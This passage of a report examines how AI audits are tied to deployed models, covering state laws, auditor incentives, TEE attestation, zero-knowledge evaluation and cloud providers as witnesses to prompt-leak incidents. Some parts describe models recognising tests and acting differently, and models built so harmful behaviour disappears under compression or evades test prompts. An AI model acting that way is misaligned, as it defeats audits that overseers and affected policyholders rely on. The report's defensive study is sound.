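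Of the American states that have begun to legislate, Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect separately (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the law, so the result will be closer to a company certificate than to a test of one model.

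California chose a voluntary scheme, in which no developer has to hire a state-recognised auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, considering misstatements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. CIO Dive reports that on the same day Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

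If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the California law treats an audit that follows a standard identified under it as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. A California court could therefore consider a good audit of the model and still find that the insurer had wrongly refused the claim.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether the state should have such a scheme and license its auditors, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

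Where no law requires an audit, customers may press for one. The Decoder names business customers and insurers as the groups most likely to demand audits. In this case, the insurer is a customer of the developer and could have made an audit a condition of the contract.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for giving assessments to private firms hired by the companies they assess. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay and possible alternatives.

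Existing rules address the cruder forms of this problem. California's law allows a developer to pay its auditor at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Under the AI Act, a developer must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. These requirements make it harder for a developer to take a bad model from one auditor to the next until one wrongly approves it. But an auditor that reports an unwelcome result can still lose the client the following year, even if its fee was fixed.

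A simple calculation shows the size of the temptation. Let R be the profit from future work that the auditor keeps by signing a false statement, d the probability that somebody discovers it, and L the auditor's loss if they do. For an auditor who considers only money, signing pays when

R > d × L.

If R is $1.5 million, the loss has to exceed $30 million to deter the auditor when d is 5%, or $7.5 million when d is 20%.

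Each of the usual remedies changes one of these quantities. When a regulator assigns auditors at random, a lenient auditor can't expect the same client to return, so R falls. Paying auditors from a common pool also lowers R, because their income depends less on whether the client is satisfied. Re-inspection by a second team raises d, and legal liability raises L.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. One group of plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second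 team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

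The effect on the auditors is very large, and because the experiment was randomized, it is hard to attribute the effect to anything but the reforms. But the experiment introduced the reforms together, so it does not show how much random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements would achieve without the other. Most AI audits are also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke. A second team could rerun the 500 test claims on the same model and compare the scores, provided it had the file with the right hash. Checking a judgement that a company makes safety decisions responsibly would be harder, because two honest auditors could disagree. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and there may be very few who can examine a frontier model.

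Some current rules resemble parts of the Gujarat reforms. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the developer cannot choose its auditor. Accreditation bodies also watch some certifiers at work, which the Canadian programme calls witnessing. A certifier that knows it is being watched will probably behave well, so witnessing is a better test of competence than of honesty.

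### Who answers for a false certificate

Both chains require auditors to carry insurance or an equivalent, but this does not guarantee compensation for people harmed by a false certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 requires cover in proportion to the client's revenue. A note in the standard excludes product liability and limits the cover to damage from organisational failures to follow ISO/IEC 42001. If the insurer's model wrongly refuses claims, the auditor's cover may not extend to the policyholders. A policyholder also has no contract with the auditor and may never have heard of it.

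The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. A patient sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or study the manufacturer's business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law largely determined whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

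The ruling concerned older rules for medical devices, and courts may read the AI Act differently. But it suggests that a policyholder would have to prove more than an invalid result, because the auditor could answer that it had followed the prescribed procedure and that the developer had deceived it. A detailed signed statement would make that defence easier to test. If the auditor signed that it had the model's weights and ran 500 claims through the model, a court can ask for the records of those runs. If the certificate contains only the word "conforms", the policyholder has to reconstruct what the auditor did.

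## Tying an audit result to the model that is served

An audit covers only the weights the auditor tested, but the insurer's software sends each claim to whatever model the cloud provider is serving at the time, which may be a later version.

Providers can update a model without changing its public name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became unusually agreeable after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

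Ristea and Mavroudis also examined model names that include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which many auditors treat as fixed. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. OpenAI returned a "system fingerprint" with each response, a code for the configuration that produced it. Each name's responses had between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 19% of them. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new one may only mean that the request went to a different type of machine. The experiment is good evidence that customers can't use these codes to recognise an audited system, but weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

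*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured bias by asking models how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini had used. The fourth, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, showed a significantly different pattern of bias overall, although none of the nine separate effects changed significantly under the strictest test. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, while New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

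### How Attestable Audits works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both the audit and the service inside TEEs and comparing the hash of the audited model with that of the served model. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the auditor keeps the tests secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them.

The design has three protocols, each with its own TEE. The parties first check each TEE by remote attestation, then encrypt their files so that only that TEE can read them.

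The preparation step is for models too large for the TEE that runs the audit. The developer sends the full model to the TEE, which quantizes it, returns the compressed model to the developer, and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions.

For the audit, a new TEE receives the compressed model from the developer, and the test program and data from the auditor, who has agreed both with a regulator. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases a single overall score. It then publishes a signed statement in a transparency log, linking the score to the hashes of the model and the tests. However, the signed data in the paper's pseudocode include the two hashes but not the score. A real system would have to sign the score too, because otherwise somebody could attach a different score to a valid signature.

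**Service.** Another TEE downloads these statements from the log and includes them in its own report, so users can see the audit result before they send anything. The developer loads a model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one in the statements. Otherwise it accepts encrypted prompts and returns each answer with a signed record of the model and its audit score.

| Step | What the developer learns | What the auditor learns | What users learn |
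|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The compressed weights | The hashes of both versions | The hashes of both versions |
| Audit | The score and the hash of the tests | The score and the hash of the model | The score and both hashes |
| Service | Nothing about prompts or answers | Nothing new | Their own answers, with the model's hash and score |

If the provider in the insurer's case had tried to serve version 4 using version 3's audit, the service would not have started. Schnabl and colleagues note that the check also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the records in court to show that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

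Because the tests are secret, users see only a hash and must trust the auditor and the regulator about the tests' quality. A court could order the auditor to produce the tests, then use the hash to check that they are the ones the TEE ran.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro with a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke toxic answers). They could use only CPUs on Nitro, so they compared the results with those from the same 4-bit model outside the TEE and from an uncompressed model on an Nvidia GPU.

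| | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its prices show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor outside the TEE ($2.61, compared with $0.12 for the GPU). The TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because its machine costs twice as much to rent. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU.

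Schnabl and colleagues reply that most of the overhead comes from running the model without a GPU, and that a suitable GPU could probably reduce it to about fivefold. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) later supported this by running MMLU on the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. The run took 7.93 minutes, and hashing and signing took up 2.46% of that time. This share rose to 11% when the program read the test data from disk as needed instead of loading it all first. The comparison runs also used TDX, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself.

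Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection for a model of this size. But PAL*M assumes that the model fits in one GPU's memory, and Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest quantizing models that don't. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead has ordinary accelerators run the main computation and record commitments to it, while a TEE checks parts of it.

The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which signature to accept. This would make the result harder to dispute, but it would also increase the risk of theft, because every TEE would receive the weights and tests and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

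### Whether the compressed model stands in for the full one

Schnabl and colleagues say that the preparation step lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is a valid approximation. The signed statement does not support this by itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues define exactly what their equivalent, a "proof of quantization", establishes. In simplified form, it is

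M′ = Opt(M, settings),

where M is the original model, M′ the compressed one and Opt a compression method from a known list. The TEE signs the hashes of these items. The statement shows that a known program turned M into M′, but not that M′ behaves like M.

That requires comparing the two models' answers. Their MMLU scores, 51.4% for the compressed model and 58.9% for the GPU model, suggest a sizeable gap. The TEE did not cause it, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the TEE. But the GPU run also used different software and a different context size, the amount of text that the model can read at once. The compressed model's score also rises to 57.4% if one ignores answers that the scoring program could not read. The paper's text also gives 54.6% for the GPU model without explaining how this relates to the 58.9%.

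In a separate test outside the TEE, Schnabl and colleagues compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The 4-bit version answered 56.2% of the MMLU questions correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5%, with unreadable answers again excluded. The 4-bit version gave 12 toxic responses out of 500, and the 8-bit version gave 11. This suggests that 4-bit compression changes average scores very little compared with 8-bit, but the test did not include the full-precision model.

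Models with similar average accuracy can also decide individual cases differently. Suppose the full and compressed models each wrongly refuse 10 of 500 valid claims, but not the same 10. Both score 98%, yet one may refuse a policyholder's claim that the other would have approved. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) reports differences of this general kind in sparse models, which save memory by leaving out some of the weights. Those that matched the originals' accuracy still behaved measurably differently, and in several settings some did worse on corrupted inputs. Because this is a different form of compression, the result shows only that equal accuracy is not enough to treat two models as interchangeable.

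A dishonest developer might train a full model whose harmful behaviour disappears under compression. The easiest solution, which the protocol allows, is to serve the compressed model that the auditor tested. If the developer wants to serve the full model, the auditor can test it on a GPU, provided it fits.

### What a good score leaves open

MMLU tests general knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a model reads a water-damage policy correctly. Even a well-chosen test may not match the conditions of use. In the prototype's MMLU run, the model's instructions began by calling it a knowledgeable assistant. An insurer might instead tell the same model to apply every exclusion strictly, which could lead to many more refusals without changing the hash of the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore count instructions, safety filters, document retrieval and settings as part of the system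 that an audit claim must identify. The TEE that serves the model would need to check all of them against the audited versions.

A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. Keeping the test data secret prevents the developer from training on the questions, but the model still has to read them and may recognise the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studies audits run with Petri, a tool that uses one model to invent scenarios for testing another. It cites earlier work in which models rated transcripts of Petri audits as less realistic than matching transcripts of real use 95% of the time.

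The paper narrows this gap in two ways. In the first, the auditing model proposes several next moves and a copy of the tested model selects the most realistic. In the second, the audit runs in the same software that surrounds the model in real use. With the first method, the tested models' output was less likely to mention being tested, although a model could detect a test without mentioning it. Comparing hashes cannot detect a difference between behaviour in audits and in real use, because the same weights produce both.

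### When updates come faster than audits

Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, not on fixed dates, and having providers identify the model version in every response. Attestable Audits enforces the first recommendation by refusing to load a changed model, so every update needs a new audit. This is manageable for an automatic benchmark that takes eight minutes, but would be impractical for an audit in which people spend weeks interviewing staff and trying to make the model misbehave.

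Several projects try to make audits easier to repeat. *Cove*, a framework with an open-source version for Intel TDX, lets developers and auditors build audits from reusable parts instead of designing a new protocol each time. TikTok's ManaTEE tool runs standard benchmarks on confidential models inside a TEE. The LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an openly available language model in a TEE to make recurring checks on a developer's internal practices. This might eventually cover some work that now needs people, but how reliable the findings are would depend on the model doing the checking.

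*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated audits by attesting to a safety filter instead of the model. A TEE signs a statement that a particular open-source filter ran before the agent returned its response. The developer can change the agent behind the filter without invalidating the scheme. In tests on AWS Nitro, the filters and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE.

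The statement is only as useful as the filter. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public code to look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their scheme as proof of safety. In the insurer's case, a filter that blocks offensive language would not prevent a polite but wrongful refusal.

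All these schemes need the provider's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can compare the service's responses with those of the audited model, but the responses may differ even if the provider is honest, because it may have changed the settings or the numerical format. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers or miss modified versions of the model. The paper proposes listing the permitted configurations in the claim itself and rejecting a service only if none of them explains its responses. Auditors could likewise state which settings and compressed versions their results cover. But Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider able to recognise the test prompts could adjust a changed model to give the expected answers.

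### Zero-knowledge evaluation

A developer can also prove an audit score mathematically, without a TEE. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this on several small models. For each test question x, the developer publishes the model's answer y with a zero-knowledge proof that

y = f(x, W), and the hash of W is H(W),

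where f is the model's computation and W its secret weights. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers. A further proof can combine them, so that the public sees the score but not the individual answers.

The hash also links the score to later use. The provider can return each answer immediately and later prove that weights with the same hash produced it, a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The provider can instead prove only the answers that customers challenge, which takes much less computation overall but leaves the other answers unproven. The proofs involve some rounding, so the provider only has to reproduce the answer within a margin.

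In 2024, generating proofs took too much time and storage for any useful language model. The largest language model in the experiments had 250,000 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many. Proving a single token from the smaller model took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take 16 days. Checking each proof took less than three seconds.

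Later work has extended such proofs to large language models and to other properties. Liang and colleagues' system proves the score that committed weights reach on public text. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) tests whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The developer commits to the model and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show the model's answers on reference data. The protocol groups the answers by confidence and alerts the auditor if confidence and accuracy differ too much in any group. This could expose an insurer's model trained to understate its confidence about claims from certain neighbourhoods, provided the reference data included such claims.

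*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) reduces the auditor's work in another way, by having the developer score a large sample and the auditor rescore a small part of it. Let g be the smallest error in the overall rate that the auditor needs to detect. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but with the developer's help about 1/g is enough.

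Suppose the developer reports how often its model wrongly refuses valid claims, and the auditor wants to detect an error of one percentage point, so g = 0.01. The auditor draws 10,000 claims, and the developer reports a result for each. To shift the rate by one point, the developer must falsify at least 100 results. If the auditor rechecks k claims at random, the chance of missing all the false results is at most about

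(1 − g)^k,

which is roughly 5% for k = 300. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 claims, but experts need to reassess only 300 of them. This saves a lot when each assessment takes an hour.

Honest experts may also disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. Couteau and colleagues show that their method tolerates this as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement. If experts disagree on 2% of claims, for example, the auditor can only detect errors larger than 4 percentage points.

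The work is theoretical. It assumes that the auditor can query the model and that nobody changes it during the audit. The method does not show that customers later get answers from the same model. To show that, the developer would still have to serve the model from a TEE that checks its hash, or prove individual answers when customers challenge them.

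## Cloud providers as signers

If a service neither checks the model's hash in a TEE nor proves cryptographically which model produced its answers, a court that wants to know which model ran has to ask the company that owned the machines. A cloud provider can truthfully sign only what it could observe, which depends on whether it was renting out machines, hosting someone else's model or serving its own.

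### What the provider can observe

A provider that rents out bare machines leaves the software to the customer. Its billing records show the account, the type and number of chips, and the hours used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these records, combined with basic data on hardware use, are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to measure the computing power consumed. But the provider cannot tell which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

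Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. The developer can have done no more than

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider could sign this figure as an upper limit for its own machines. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the true total was about 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The 2.1 × 10²⁵ figure is only an estimate, because it depends on how busy the chips were. If the developer had split the run equally among three providers, each would have seen about 0.7 × 10²⁵, and nobody could establish the total without statements from all three.

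In the insurer's case, the provider hosts a model service. Its own software loads the weights and sends each request to a machine, so it can record much more. The insurer's log already contains the model's name. The provider can link that name to a hash by signing a statement that the machines answering requests for that name on the day of the refusal had loaded weights with hash 4be1…. It has to compute this hash from the files it loads, because if it copies the hash from the developer's manifest, its signature adds nothing to the developer's.

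If a developer sends only encrypted weights and releases the key through a key broker, the provider never sees the model. The provider can't itself confirm which model ran, so the model's hash has to come from the hardware's report.

A provider that serves its own model, as Google does with Gemini, can also sign statements about the model's training. It knows more about that training than any other host could, but the court then has only the developer's statements about itself.

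| Statement | Rents out machines | Hosts a model service | Serves its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours used | Yes | Yes, for the service as a whole | Yes, for the service as a whole |
| Software image loaded | The image the machine started from, but not what the customer installed later | Yes | Yes |
| Model named in the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights loaded | No | Yes, unless the developer encrypts them | Yes |
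| How the developer trained the model | No | No | Yes, as the developer |

### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to enlist cloud providers to help enforce rules on the most capable AI systems. Providers could serve in four roles, much as banks already identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

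As a securer, the provider protects weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information, such as who used how much computing power, so that investigators can link an incident to a customer. As a verifier, it checks, for example, whether a customer reported its training compute correctly or a deployed model has the certificate it needs. As an enforcer, it limits or refuses service to customers who break the rules.

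A court mainly needs the cloud provider to keep records. Verifying requires closer inspection, and a provider that had to check a model's audit certificate before serving the model might be liable for a bad check, which would give it a reason to defend its own work in court. The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, such as the one in the insurer's case, although Heim and colleagues say the four roles could be useful there too.

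US law has moved away from the proposal. Heim and colleagues built their main example on Executive Order 14110, under which the government was starting to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked. It also lists the EU's compute threshold, which is in force, and a British code, which is not a statute. All three cover computing power used in training and have no provisions on inference, so none would have required the insurer's provider to record which model it was serving.

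The idea is also harder to extend to inference in practice. Ansari points out that schemes for identifying customers suit a few large companies that commit to long training runs, whereas a model service receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at inference, and found that fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider already uses in production. This doesn't mean that anyone has built a complete or reliable mechanism from that technology. The result also holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and its users have limited skills, and in a dispute over which model ran, that company may have a reason to lie. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other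 two.

### What customers can buy in late 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent virtual machines that can produce hardware reports. The providers differ in whose root key the customer has to accept and in how much of their own software runs between the customer and the hardware. An insurer with enough engineers could run a model on such a machine and collect the reports itself. A company that sends its requests to a hosted model service gets a report only if the service passes one on.

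Some smaller companies do so and advertise it as "private inference". *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists Phala and NEAR AI among them. It also reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on the subject. The market is still tiny. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many providers.

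On 16 September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The encrypted version runs a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors, together with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The customer's data stays encrypted until it is inside this protected environment, and Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read it. The encrypted version costs the same as the ordinary one.

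Cohere registers the correct measurements for its own software with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that can confirm that a machine matches them when it starts. Intel is therefore the verifier, but Cohere supplies the values Intel checks against. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can look for code that logs or exports data.

Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check runs for every request or only when the machine starts. This matters to the insurer because a report made when the machine started, six weeks before the refusal, would not rule out a change in between. Govindassamy's description doesn't mention the weights, so a customer who expects a dispute over model versions should ask whether the report covers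 them.

### Requests marked for no retention

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published evidence that several inference providers had failed to keep customers' prompts private. Some of these prompts were labeled Zero Data Retention (ZDR), meaning the provider promised not to store them after processing.

Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company planted canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a secret that nobody has an honest reason to use. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Someone could learn a key only by reading the prompt that contained it, so any attempt to use the key identified the leaked prompt.

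*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the three break-ins the researchers found. None of the three providers knew until the researchers told them. In the largest break-in, the thief took every planted prompt sent during a few short periods in late October. Some stolen prompts came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was evidently copying traffic as it arrived.

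Other leaks required no break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI inference offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. A separate router passed some of its traffic to that marketplace without disclosing it. A Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no collection or no retention. It also opened links in prompts that customers had sent to American companies reselling its models.

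Reuters reported that Dragos had named MiniMax as a company that exposed data despite users' opt-outs, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026) reports that MiniMax has acknowledged that its security system saved links from prompts, including some from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and later opened them.

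OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), posted on 22 November, that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model) and notified all customers who might be affected. Some endpoints lost the label only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. The company had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), though Miller reports that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

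A private gateway thus took on two of Heim and colleagues' roles, those of verifier and enforcer, without any law requiring it. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method for regular use and will require validation before it restores the label to an endpoint. The method has a limitation, since it can detect only thieves who use what they steal. If a thief tries a random 1% of the stolen keys, the chance that n planted keys reveal the theft is

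1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 10% for 10 keys and 87% for 200. A provider that quietly stores prompts and never touches the keys would pass every time.

### What a signature would have changed

A provider can truthfully sign that it loaded certain weights, because its software observes the loading. It is much harder for the provider to vouch that it kept nothing, because that claim covers every disk, backup and employee, and every intruder the provider hasn't noticed. The three companies that suffered break-ins could have signed that claim in good faith.

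| What happened | If the provider had signed a no-retention promise | If the customer had checked a hardware report |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied requests as they arrived | The signature would have verified and the promise would have been false | The customer encrypts the prompt for the program inside the TEE, so the intruder gets unreadable data |
| Marketplace sellers logged prompts | The customer has evidence against a seller who signed | A seller without approved software fails the check |
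| A router forwarded requests in secret | The customer has evidence if the router had also signed a list of its subcontractors | The check fails unless the final machine runs the approved software |
| The provider's own software saved links | The customer has evidence of a broken promise | The check helps only if somebody has read the code and found the part that saves them |

The measures in the middle column would mostly have helped customers claim damages afterwards. The last column describes prevention, which works only if the service uses its hardware properly and the customer checks the right things.

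Phala is the most instructive case because it sells only TEE-based inference. Its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also needed to get in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. An outside developer had already reported similar cases of software left in bypass mode handling Phala's production traffic.

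At NEAR AI, the fault was in the approved software. The program that served its models had a control route for updating weights, which could turn incoming data into running code. NEAR AI had not set a password on its control routes, and a second bug, in its own proxy, let an outsider reach one. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on the server, including those in confidential mode. A genuine hardware report would have correctly identified the software that contained the flaw.

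Publishing the code nearly prevented the attack. Teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had noted the missing password in August but overlooked the two steps that the attacker later used. In another service, Venice, four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that could let an insider read encrypted answers. An attested program is easier to examine than a secret one, but someone competent still has to examine it, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services.

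Kang reports an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that is closer to the court's question. The audit found nine recurring types of failure. Verification sometimes succeeded even when the service was running a different model, when nobody had checked the settings, or when nobody had shown that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request. A customer could have collected valid reports throughout and still been wrong about which model decided the claim.

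Kang's group proposes filling part of the gap by proving mathematically what the approved program can do. Its Bastion project proves that an unmodified program for running Llama-2-7B can't create, change or delete files and can write output only to one designated private channel. This is a stronger assurance about retention than a reviewer's opinion, but the proof covers one small program, and the engines that commercial services use are far more complicated.

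### The cloud provider as a witness

The best argument for accepting a cloud provider's signature is that the provider has custody of the machines and is often the only party that observed what happened. It also has less at stake in many disputes than the insurer or the policyholder. If the dispute is only about whether version 3 or version 4 ran, a provider that served the version the insurer ordered has no obvious reason to lie.

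The court should give much more weight to records the provider signed on the day of the refusal than to a statement it signed eighteen months later, especially if the insurer received a copy at the time. On the day of the refusal, the provider doesn't yet know that anyone will sue or which answer will help it. Eighteen months later it will know both, and it may have discovered that it had served the wrong version.

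Reputation and legal exposure also count in the provider's favour, and the November events give some evidence on both. Most of Phala's traffic had come from OpenRouter, which sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to 11 November, then stopped. Phala's reputation suffered severely, but only after outsiders had found the problem. Contracts were less effective. Kang notes that the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite agreeing by contract not to.

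A large cloud provider is harder to punish than a small inference provider, which customers can replace in an afternoon. An insurer that has built its systems on a large cloud might need years to leave. So few companies operate at this scale that a court may also struggle to find a second cloud provider to confirm or contradict the first. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were examining the market's concentration and the providers' ties to AI companies.

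The most direct conflict of interest comes from cloud providers' ties to AI developers. Microsoft has partnered with and invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic, and all three also build their own models. A provider might therefore be reluctant to confirm that its partner's model wrongly refused thousands of claims, or too willing to confirm it about a competitor's model. The risk is smaller for a narrow technical statement, such as the hash of the weights, than for a judgement about whether the model was safe, because other evidence can contradict a false hash. A court could reasonably accept the technical statement from a provider with a stake in the outcome but refuse its judgement about safety.

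The provider also answers to its home government. If a European court relies on an American cloud provider, American authorities might order the company to withhold records or stop serving a customer. Heim and colleagues expected foreign governments to raise such concerns, and warned that closer oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a model-serving company with a state's resources. This hardly matters for an ordinary insurance claim, but a government checking whether another country is complying with an AI treaty shouldn't rely on that country's cloud companies.

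A relying party can reduce several of these risks by asking for the chip's report as well as the provider's statement. The chip maker has no stake in whether one cloud provider's account is accepted, although it too has large customers to please. The provider's statement supplies information that the chip cannot, such as who the customer was and where the machine was located.

### How closely a provider should look

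Any change that would let a cloud provider attest to more about an AI system would also let it see more of what runs on its servers. A claim file may contain photographs of someone's home, bank details and the names of children. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Developers also object that inspection would give a competitor access to their models and methods.

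Heim and colleagues reply that the most useful facts, the type and size of a customer's work, can be learned without such access. This is convincing for training, where the main question is how much computing power was used. It helps the court little, because the same billing records would fit version 3 and version 4 equally well. A customer might also disguise one kind of work as another, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

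For anything more detailed, they suggest confidential computing, with which a customer could prove a particular property of its work without revealing the rest. In 2024 they thought this needed further research. Since then Cohere and others have begun to sell parts of it, but the failures at Phala and NEAR AI show that the engineering is still immature. It is still the better direction, because the alternative is for providers to store readable prompts, which can leak. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked.

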